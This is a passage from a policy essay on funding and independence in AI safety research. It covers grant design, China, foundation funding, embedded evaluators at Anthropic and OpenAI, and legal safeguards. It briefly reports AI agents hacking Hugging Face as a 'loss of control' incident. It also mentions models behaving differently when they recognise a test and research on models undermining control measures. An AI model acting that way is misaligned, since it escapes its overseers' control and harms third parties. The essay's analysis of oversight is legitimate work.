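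A sponsor that funds a short list of topics is therefore betting on some of these guesses. Suppose four lines of research each have a 20% chance of success, and extra money does not improve the odds for any of them. A sponsor that puts all its money into one line has a 20% chance of success. If the same money supports all four, and they succeed or fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

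That gain shrinks if the four lines tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail for the same reasons. It covers only methods that try to make a system safe through training and design, but describes monitoring, safety evaluations and other outside checks as promising additions because they work so differently. The same reasoning applies to sponsors. If four foundations all fund the same popular approach, their projects can all fail for the same reason, even if each foundation is independent of government.

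A single ministry could also fund all four lines, and scientists have given governments long lists of topics to choose from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a five-part chapter on risk assessment, which ranges from evaluations of whole systems to the risk of losing control of them, and further chapters on building safe systems. The list leaves out little, but it has the weakness Polanyi complained of at the Royal Society, because it gives an official with a limited budget little help in choosing between topics.

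Relying on one sponsor is riskier than relying on several because its mistakes affect every project at once. When Peter Kyle narrowed AISI's remit in 2025, he removed bias as a subject for the whole institute on the same day. The sponsor also decides what counts as AI safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that researchers have reached no consensus on the field's definition, and considers a broad one that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. A sponsor with a narrower definition rules out some subjects before comparing any proposals.

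Keeping ministers out of funding decisions would not guarantee varied research either. Polanyi wanted scientific opinion to guide grants, whether the money was public or private. He admitted that scientific opinion would sometimes discourage or suppress original work, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks. That risk is probably larger in a young field like AI risk, where a few dozen people may review most of the proposals, than in the chemistry he knew.

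The jigsaw analogy also supports the freedom to publish at least as strongly as the freedom to choose topics. Helpers who chose their own pieces but couldn't see each other's work would do no better than those who worked alone. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told their testing centre to stop publishing assessments. This interrupted the same kind of coordination for everyone outside the government, however much freedom the centre's scientists still had over their methods.

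### The Howard Hughes comparison

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, applied to the NIH for a government grant to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. The NIH gave him the money anyway, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not found strong evidence in time. The method worked, the reviewers of his next application congratulated him on ignoring the earlier advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for it.

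One success does not show how often such risky projects succeed, or whether other scientists would attempt them if their funding were more secure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this by comparing two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, usually appoints scientists for five years and renews most of them at least once. It chooses people rather than projects, so they can drop an unpromising idea whenever they like. They also get detailed advice from eminent scientists, and anyone it does not renew receives two more years of funding while looking for other money. The standard NIH grant typically ran for three years, funded a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

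HHMI is also as lenient with its scientists as it claims to be. At the first review, it ended 15.5% of appointments, and the scientists' recent output made no clear difference to the decision. At the second review, it ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and output mattered a good deal.

A fair comparison was hard to find because HHMI picks scientists who are already doing very well. Azoulay and colleagues studied the 73 investigators HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 who did not leave voluntarily. As controls, they chose 393 biologists in similar fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, but whose prize money was small enough that they still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere.

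They then estimated each scientist's probability *p* of an HHMI appointment from the influential papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory, earlier NIH funding, sex, degree, career stage and type of laboratory. They excluded four HHMI scientists whose records were too strong for any control to be comparable, and 45 prize winners from the control group who had almost no chance of appointment. This left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 controls. The preferred analysis weights each control by *p*/(1 − *p*), so a prize winner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1 and one with a 10% chance has a weight of 0.11. With these weights, the controls resemble the HHMI scientists on the factors used to estimate *p*. The analysis then compares how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, which removes the effect of any lasting difference not included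 in the estimate, such as talent or ambition.

In this analysis, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the 5% most cited in their year by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse, judged by citations, than their least successful paper from before the appointment. Their work used newer keywords, overlapped less with their own earlier research, and attracted citations from a wider range of journals. If secure funding led people to take risks, both successes and failures would be expected to increase. The increase in failures is harder to explain if HHMI had only picked scientists who were about to become more successful anyway.

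For the first three years the two groups produced about the same amount, and the controls may have produced slightly more. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a study that stopped at the end of a normal grant would have found no gain.

The main doubt is still selection. HHMI's judges may be good at spotting people who are about to branch out, and no adjustment for past papers can rule that out. HHMI's generous budgets are another doubt, since per dollar its scientists published no more papers than scientists with NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and that the detailed advice could get worse in a larger programme because it takes so much of leading scientists' time. They also could not separate the effect of longer funding from that of the advice or the freedom to change projects.

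Studies of long-term incentives in business have had similar results. Azoulay and colleagues cite Lerner and Wulf (2007), who found that companies produced more heavily cited patents when they gave the heads of their research laboratories larger deferred rewards, while short-term incentives made no difference. Tian and Wang (2010) found that start-ups were more innovative when their investors tolerated failure.

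The comparison does not show that researchers do better work when they are independent of government. The NIH grants in the study also funded questions that scientists had proposed themselves, and scientists, not ministers, reviewed the proposals. The study is therefore evidence for patient, flexible funding, which a government could also provide. It also measures success by citations, but an AI paper can be cited thousands of times without making any system safer, and a finding that leads a company to fix a dangerous flaw may never appear in a journal.

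### What a short grant does to a risky project

The length of a grant can decide what a researcher works on. Suppose a risky project has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 10, which would arrive in year four, while a safe project is certain to produce a result worth 1 in year two. On average the risky project is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice as much as the safe one.

Suppose the researcher has a three-year grant, and her funder renews only 20% of the grants that have no results by then. The risky project now produces a result only if the funder renews the grant and the idea works, so it is worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 to her. She will choose the safe project, although she knows the risky one is better. If the grant lasts five years instead, the risky project is worth the full 2 and she will choose it, even though she was equally free to choose it on the three-year grant.

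A funder could keep short grants and still get most of this benefit by judging the quality of the attempt. With a three-year grant, the risky project becomes the better choice once the chance of renewal without early results rises above 50%. If that chance were as high as at HHMI's first review, where about 85% of scientists kept their appointments, the risky project would be worth about 1.7.

Political risk reduces the value of a long grant. Suppose the five-year project studies the government's own use of AI and officials might cancel it in any year before it produces a result, while the safe project faces no such risk. If the chance of cancellation is about 16% a year, the five-year project has only a 50% chance of lasting four years, its value falls to 1, and the researcher has no reason to prefer it. A 16% annual risk would be high for an ordinary grant, but after the American cancellations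 of 2025, a researcher on a sensitive subject might not think it absurd.

Independence from government can therefore add to the benefits of a long grant. Gustavo Manso's economic theory, which underlies the HHMI study, implies that a funder encourages more exploration if it can commit to keep paying after poor early results, even when stopping would by then look sensible. Ministers find such commitments difficult because their successors can withdraw them. A promise in a policy paper, such as the one to fund AISI until 2030, is worth less to a researcher than a contract or an agency with its own statute, even if the sum is the same.

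### Too slow for AI?

The strongest objection to long-term funding is that AI may not allow the time. One OpenAI model failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network test, and a later one passed it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that monitors the risks of advanced models, announced in August 2026 that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the headlines of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. If the most dangerous period comes within three years, a programme whose benefits appear in year five will be too late to help.

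Suppose the worked example also includes a 30% chance each year that changes in AI will make the result useless before it arrives. The risky project is then worth 2 × 0.7⁴ = 0.48 and the safe one 0.7² = 0.49, so the risky project no longer has an advantage. At 10% a year, it is still well ahead, at 1.31 against 0.81. The case for long funding therefore depends on how quickly a particular kind of knowledge goes out of date. A test written for this year's models may be useful for only months, whereas a way of reading the inner workings of neural networks could remain useful for as long as companies build systems from them.

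Polanyi accepted that scientists might willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. This exception depends on their willingness, so it is weak if few of them agree there is an emergency. Many AI researchers do not think a catastrophe is close, and a minister who does may reasonably want a team that has to work on the risk.

Defenders of long funding can reply that it does not have to tie researchers to one topic. HHMI funds a scientist's salary and laboratory but lets the scientist choose the work, so its scientists can change direction faster than people on short grants. NIH applicants in the study had to plan experiments far ahead, and a new application took at least three months to review. An AI researcher funded on HHMI's terms could drop a study of chatbots as soon as she decided that autonomous agents mattered more. Long appointments might also attract people from AI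 companies, who would give up a high salary more readily for seven secure years than for two.

This is a good reply, but free researchers do not always move quickly. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed eight current and former HHMI investigators about how they had used their freedom. Some had started new projects at once, but others had waited until their first renewal to try anything different. When new models need urgent testing, a director who can assign staff is likely to be faster than scientists who each choose their own work. A charity or a company can also run a directed team, so the director need not be a minister.

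Urgency is also no reason for short grants. A government in a hurry should want researchers to spend their time on research, yet an NIH applicant might submit the same proposal several times, and a laboratory on a two-year grant spends much of that time looking for more money. UKRI's move towards larger and longer awards suggests that even funders with government priorities recognise this problem. A ministry that wants fast answers could hire staff on secure contracts, as AISI does for some of its work, and change their tasks when the technology changes. The researchers would then have long-term support without being independent of the ministry.

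### AI safety research in China

If AI risk researchers need independence from government, countries where they lack it should produce little good research. China is the best test, because its universities and main research academies answer to the state and it has several of the world's leading AI developers.

Chinese researchers are publishing far more on AI safety than they used to. Concordia AI's database recorded a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, by the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Measured from 2024, the increase is three- to fourfold, because Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had already counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months. The number of AI papers of every kind has also grown, and a count does not measure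 quality, although Concordia judged in 2024 that quality and relevance had improved substantially.

These papers cover many of the same subjects as research elsewhere. In 2024 they included work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models seek power. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports more recent work on safer models for designing proteins and on the risk that AI agents copy themselves, and its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* lists work on interpretability and agent security. Researchers responded quickly when the agent software OpenClaw became a national concern. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a security framework from Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group, an auditing tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, and a software patch from a state academy and two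 universities.

State backing may even have helped. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Chinese AI companies acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. It also cites an observation that the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations had moved closer to those in the United States and Britain. State control and market pressure are different dangers, and here the state-backed laboratory seems to have done more than the companies.

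Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Chinese scientists were nevertheless publishing on power-seeking and self-replication, so the ranking evidently did not stop them from studying the subject. By September 2026 the Chinese AI regulator was itself drawing attention to loss of control, according to the headline of another Concordia briefing. This supports Polanyi, because if researchers had followed the think tank's ranking, the regulator would have had less Chinese work to consult when it changed its mind.

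In all these subjects the danger comes from criminals, careless users or the models themselves. None concerns a government that uses AI to watch its citizens or control what they read. One reason may be how people define the field. Concordia's counts cover the safety of advanced models, and Western lists of AI safety topics often leave out state surveillance too. But Chinese researchers face a stronger obstacle. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a unit of the police ministry supplies one of the four vice-chairs of a Chinese safety standards group, alongside officials from other state bodies. Such a group is unlikely to set rules for testing the police's own systems.

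A state can define AI "safety" to include its political aims. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites a July 2026 study that found Chinese technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements. Human Rights in China campaigns against Chinese censorship, and the finding is taken from its report rather than from the study itself. But the finding is consistent with China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which describes fundamental differences between Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI. A laboratory that trains a model to avoid forbidden political subjects could count this as safety research, so an official who wanted more safety research might fund more censorship.

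The Chinese evidence counts against the claim that all AI risk research needs independence from government. Researchers who answer to a powerful state can study dangerous capabilities, self-copying agents and the inner workings of models. There is much weaker evidence that they can examine the state itself. An independent researcher in China would also have trouble doing so, even with secure funding from a foundation, because the law and the police restrict what she can publish.

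Chinese researchers also build on work that independent groups in other countries began. The Cognitive Revolution describes an event at which Chinese speakers named Constellation, an American research centre, and LISA in London as the places they hoped to match. Presenters credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and AISI, of which only AISI is part of a government. Some of the questions that Chinese scientists now study with state support therefore came from organisations whose agendas no government had set, and it is uncertain how soon state laboratories alone would have asked them.

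## Companies and foundations as the other paymasters

METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, whose work the Chinese presenters credited, don't answer to any ministry. They still need money to pay their staff, and much of METR's and Apollo's work requires access to an AI company's models. Some people therefore object that distance from government only replaces one form of dependence with another.

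### Who pays for research outside government

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety and security and to recruiting and training people for the field. That rose to $351 million in 2025, and the foundation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, about twelve times AISI's annual budget.

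The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of grant-makers on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what the other funders give. Many of its figures are guesses from public announcements, and it may count some money twice because funders give through each other. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than the foundation's own, probably because the bulletin includes a wider set of grants.

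| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders together | $20–30 million | $50–65 million |

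On these estimates, Coefficient's share falls from about 73% of the total to about 56%, so researchers have more places to apply than a year ago. But some of the new funders are closely tied to old ones or to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funds, started with money from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, who also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient has become less dependent on one couple. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors provided more than $200 million that year, out of roughly $1 billion for all its causes.

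AI companies do not appear to publish comparable totals for their own safety research, so outsiders cannot tell whether they spend more on it than the foundations do. They do have more of the computing power and staff that research needs. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Companies also support outsiders. OpenAI has run a grant programme for alignment research, Anthropic is a partner in AISI's Alignment Project, and METR has received free computing credits from companies whose models it tests.

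### How a large foundation shapes the field

Coefficient usually finds projects through its own research rather than applications, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. Its staff's view of which risks matter therefore affects the choice before any researcher writes a proposal. The head of its AI safety grants writes that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and one team at the foundation plans for that case alone, although others also plan for longer timelines. The foundation also helps create organisations it thinks should exist. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, or about twice what AISI spends in a year, went to Resolution, a new alignment laboratory under Geoffrey Irving, one of the scientists AISI had recruited from industry.

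Coefficient's quick decisions could help researchers with unusual ideas. A typical grant needs the active approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. But if a researcher fails to persuade those two people, few other funders can make a grant that large. The grants are also shorter than the Howard Hughes appointments. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, $68 million over three. People use Epoch's data to judge how soon powerful AI will arrive, so a funder with a public opinion on the subject is paying for some of the evidence. There is no sign that the funder has influenced the data.

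*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control, and argues that foundations should provide most of its budget. It says governments would be awkward funders because the body would have to monitor AI that those same governments use, and a national security ministry would prefer it to monitor other countries. It adds that foundations do not have these national interests and have already funded technically demanding organisations of similar size.

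Bollinger and colleagues describe several drawbacks of foundation funding. Foundations are not accountable to the public, and their donors can lose interest sooner than a government is voted out. AI safety philanthropy, which is mostly American with a smaller share in Britain, also brings its own assumptions about the nature and timing of the danger. They expect analysts to concentrate on the risks and institutions that their funders know best. They also say that foundations have longer horizons than elected governments, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about donors losing interest. Both can be true of different donors, but a researcher has to guess which kind she has. Their assessment rests on reasoning about incentives, since they did not compare the output of bodies with different funders.

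The critics object to which risks foundations pay people to study, but they do not accuse foundations of suppressing findings. A foundation usually has less reason to suppress findings than a ministry or an AI company, because it has no product to sell and no policy to defend in parliament. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception, since its wealth depends partly on the success of OpenAI's models.

### Testing a company from inside it

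A well-funded independent tester may still be looking at the wrong thing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. This argument serves Apollo's business interests, but the point about timing is sound.

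According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this kind of access in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

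METR gets much better terms than other evaluators. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in that tier, though Anthropic may give it more rights later. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. Their concern is real, since details of how they train a model can be both commercially valuable and relevant to its dangers. But an evaluator's freedom to publish still depends on what each company chooses to allow.

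OpenAI's terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether its models try to undermine the methods that are supposed to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it in another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

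Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers skipped a safety check. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and no document proves it, Apollo can say only that the company refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, without revealing the skipped check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise.

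Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage employees from talking to evaluators. The list of NIH grants similarly discouraged American sex researchers, although no one on it lost a grant.

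### Can an evaluator be independent of its subject?

More than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. Like *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, it rules out significant commercial ties between evaluator and company. Under its other conditions, no AI company should own or govern an evaluator or make its pay depend on its findings, and companies should admit several evaluators and let them disclose disagreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally.

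An embedded evaluator cannot fully meet Anthropic's standard, because it needs the company's hardware, offices and permission every day. Bollinger and colleagues consider computing power especially sensitive, and think an organisation that runs on a company's computers is badly placed to assess that company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but an accountant who had them might still have to withdraw from an audit.

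Goodfire is a doubtful case for another reason. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check.

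Evaluators have few other sources of income. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody has yet found a viable business model for them. Apollo and Transluce both offer software for monitoring or analysing AI agents, which could make them less dependent on grants. If AI developers became the main customers, the sales would create the kind of commercial tie that the Forum warns against in its letter.

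Independence matters more because the tests often don't give clear answers that anyone could check. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the settings in which researchers tested it. The evaluator therefore has to judge how worrying a result is, and a wish to keep access could influence that judgement even if no one falsifies a number.

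### Evidence of company influence on research

There seems to be no AI equivalent of the surveys in which public health researchers reported suppression by government funders. The available evidence concerns reputation and attention. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly about why the field does so few studies with human participants. Five interviewees, including the only one employed by a company, raised concerns about industry's influence on research or the rigour and neutrality of industry's work. Another of the five, a policy manager at a non-profit, said that companies have business reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and that people trust companies too readily because they employ the best scientists.

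These opinions come from a small group, and the interviewees who volunteered were probably already sympathetic to research with human participants, which companies have tended to neglect. Bo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Strauss and others, which found that industry papers tend to be cited more than academic papers. Companies may therefore influence which questions other researchers study, even without funding that work. But industry papers may simply be cited more because company scientists have better models and more data to write about.

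The richest funders have more influence over subjects that are expensive to study. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a major grant and had to abandon a fully planned study of people working with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. A university group can therefore run automated tests on chatbots with little funding, but it needs a big foundation, a government or a company to fund a large experiment on how chatbots affect their users. AI companies also hold the records of how millions of people use their products.

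### Government as a counterweight

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's role at its own discretion, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. People who see government as the only real counterweight to AI companies share this objection, and events in November support their view. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its new assessments also served its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. In the same month, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A foundation can pay someone to investigate such incidents, but it cannot sue the company on the public's behalf or force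 it to hand over documents.

Hatheway accepts that companies cannot be trusted to test themselves but doubts that the American government would be any more independent. The administration's stated policy is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which gives it much the same interest as the companies. In May it was considering having a group of officials and industry executives design the vetting process for new models. She would rather have a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and both public and philanthropic funding.

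The two sides are partly talking about different powers. Those who want government as a counterweight need its legal power over companies, while its critics mainly fear its control over what testers study and publish. A state could use the first power without the second by requiring companies to admit testers whom it neither employs nor directs. The White House Accord does much less, since it is voluntary and lets each company choose its evaluator. Federal and state governments can also treat AI companies differently. The federal administration praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" in the same autumn that California sued one of their companies.

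### When several funders protect researchers

A researcher with several possible funders can keep studying her subject if she loses one of them. Suppose she asks four foundations to pay for a study of how officials use AI to assess benefit claims, and each has a 70% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If they share one view of which risks matter, they will tend to refuse together, and the chance that all four refuse will be close to 70%.

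Funders with different interests can still neglect the same research. Bo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's alignment grants and AISI's Alignment Project, one from a company and the other from a ministry, both concentrated on technical research. They think the wording of such programmes discourages researchers from proposing studies with human participants. A foundation that specialises in technical safety would not fill this gap. Researchers therefore gain more from funders who disagree about the dangers of AI than from a larger number who agree.

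Bollinger and colleagues would limit the share of a body's income that any one funder or region may provide, and would count company money passed through an intermediary foundation as coming from the company. They do not name a limit, but the bulletin's estimates for 2026 suggest what one might cost. If no recipient took more than half its money from one funder, Coefficient could give at most about $790 million, and the field would lose roughly $200 million of some $1.8 billion. With a limit of a quarter, Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation would all exceed it, and total funding would fall to about $770 million unless governments or new donors made up the difference. A strict limit is therefore affordable for a few sensitive bodies, such as those that test models, but would be very expensive for the whole field.

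Limits on funding do not protect researchers' access to companies' systems. If a foundation that pays a quarter of METR's costs withdrew, METR could cut its programme or look for another donor, but no donor could replace access to Anthropic's internal systems if Anthropic ended it. METR has some protection because it also works with OpenAI, and a company that expelled a well-known evaluator would have to explain why. Researchers who study open-weight models don't need anyone's permission, but they cannot observe how a company trains and uses its unreleased models, which is where Apollo thinks the Hugging Face problem began.

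## Legal and financial safeguards, and where each fails

Scientists at AISI and the American testing centre have a single employer, so they cannot fall back on other funders as some researchers can. Their protection has to come from laws, contracts and budgets that the employer cannot change at will. Such safeguards are common in other fields, such as public auditing and economic forecasting, but governments have found ways round most of them.

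### Statutory footing

An act of parliament or congress establishes a statutory body and sets its duties, so a minister needs a vote to close the body or change those duties. This mainly protects the remit. The act protects appointments, money and publication only if it has clauses about them.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has several legal safeguards. It produces the government's official economic forecasts under a 2011 act, and the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, although it had offered to prepare one. This was legal because the act required only two forecasts a year. Parliament changed the law in 2024, so the OBR can now assess major measures even if the government does not ask.

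An AI testing institute would have the same weakness if its law let it test only what ministers referred to it, since a minister who feared a bad result could choose not to request the test. AISI does not yet have a statute. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* notes that, besides Kyle's announcement in 2024, the government promised one in its reply to a Commons committee to strengthen the institute's role.

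### Boards, fixed terms and limits on dismissal

If a board appoints the head of a research body, a minister who wants a different head has to persuade the board or replace it. A fixed term lets the head stay through an election, and a limit on dismissal bars removal for an unwelcome finding. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, has unusually strong versions of these protections. The term lasts ten years and nobody can serve twice, so the holder has little reason to seek a minister's favour. Dismissal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Collin Burns had no comparable protection when he lost his post at the American centre after four days.

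A board protects a body's independence less if the body depends on government money. The trustees of the Alan Turing Institute were legally free to refuse Peter Kyle's request for more defence work, but they agreed within weeks.

A determined government can also remove the board. Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent non-profit corporation that studies how to prevent and end wars. Under its founding law, the president could dismiss board members only for serious misconduct, or if the board or congressional committees recommended it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed most of them anyway. The remaining members replaced the institute's head, officials took over its building, and most of the staff lost their jobs. A federal judge ruled in May that the takeover was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June.

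### Trump v. Slaughter

A Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 has made limits on dismissal much less reliable in the United States. Under a 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from one of them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without such a reason. The court sided with him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

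The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's argument that the constitution gives "the executive power" to a single president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and they do so only if he can dismiss them at will. The court counted the FTC's work of making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power. Three dissenting justices replied that the constitution does not mention dismissal and that the founders disagreed about it. They also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be exempt. The court had upheld limits on dismissing the bank's governors on the same day, citing its "distinct historical tradition".

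Dozens of other commissions probably lose their protection too, but the position of an AI testing centre is less clear. The court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it said that an agency exercises that power when it enforces a law against private parties. A centre that only measures models and reports the results gives companies no orders, so Congress could argue that it may still protect the centre's director. But the old exception for expert bodies without much executive power came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority overruled whatever was left of that case.

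Congress might have a better argument if it treated the director as an "inferior officer", an official who works under someone who reports to the president. The court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of certain inferior officers appointed by department heads. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can still do so, and whether the president can dismiss such officers directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, who would include the centre's scientists.

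If Congress gave the centre power to license models or stop a release, the president could almost certainly fire its director at will. American legislators who want an independent tester therefore have a constitutional reason to keep it separate from the regulator.

They could also rely on procedural rules, which the ruling left in place. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointees, a minimum number of members for any decision, and votes that need more than a simple majority. The effect of such rules would depend heavily on their details. Suppose a testing centre had a board of five and needed four votes for any decision. If every report needed the board's approval, the president could block them all by dismissing two members. If reports came out automatically unless the board voted to withhold them, the same dismissals would leave the board unable to stop publication,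 at least until the Senate approved replacements.

The British Parliament faces no such constitutional limit and can protect an official as strongly as it likes, but it can also withdraw the protection by a simple majority.

### The Haldane principle

British ministers and scientists often cite the Haldane principle as the main protection for publicly funded research. They usually take it to mean that researchers, not ministers, choose individual projects, but the legal version is weaker. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it as the principle that decisions on individual proposals are "best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. Because the definition does not specify who decides, a minister who read the reviews and then rejected a proposal would arguably have complied.

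The duty is also limited, because the minister need only "have regard to" the principle when giving UKRI a grant, setting the grant's conditions or issuing a direction. In English law, this means the minister must consider the principle seriously but may depart from it for good reasons. Parliament used the same wording to protect universities, whose regulator must have regard to their institutional autonomy along with competition, quality and student choice.

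Section 103 applies only to money for UKRI's research councils, so it does not cover grants that a ministry makes itself, such as those from AISI's Alignment Project. It also does not restrict the choice of themes, which is how most government steering happens.

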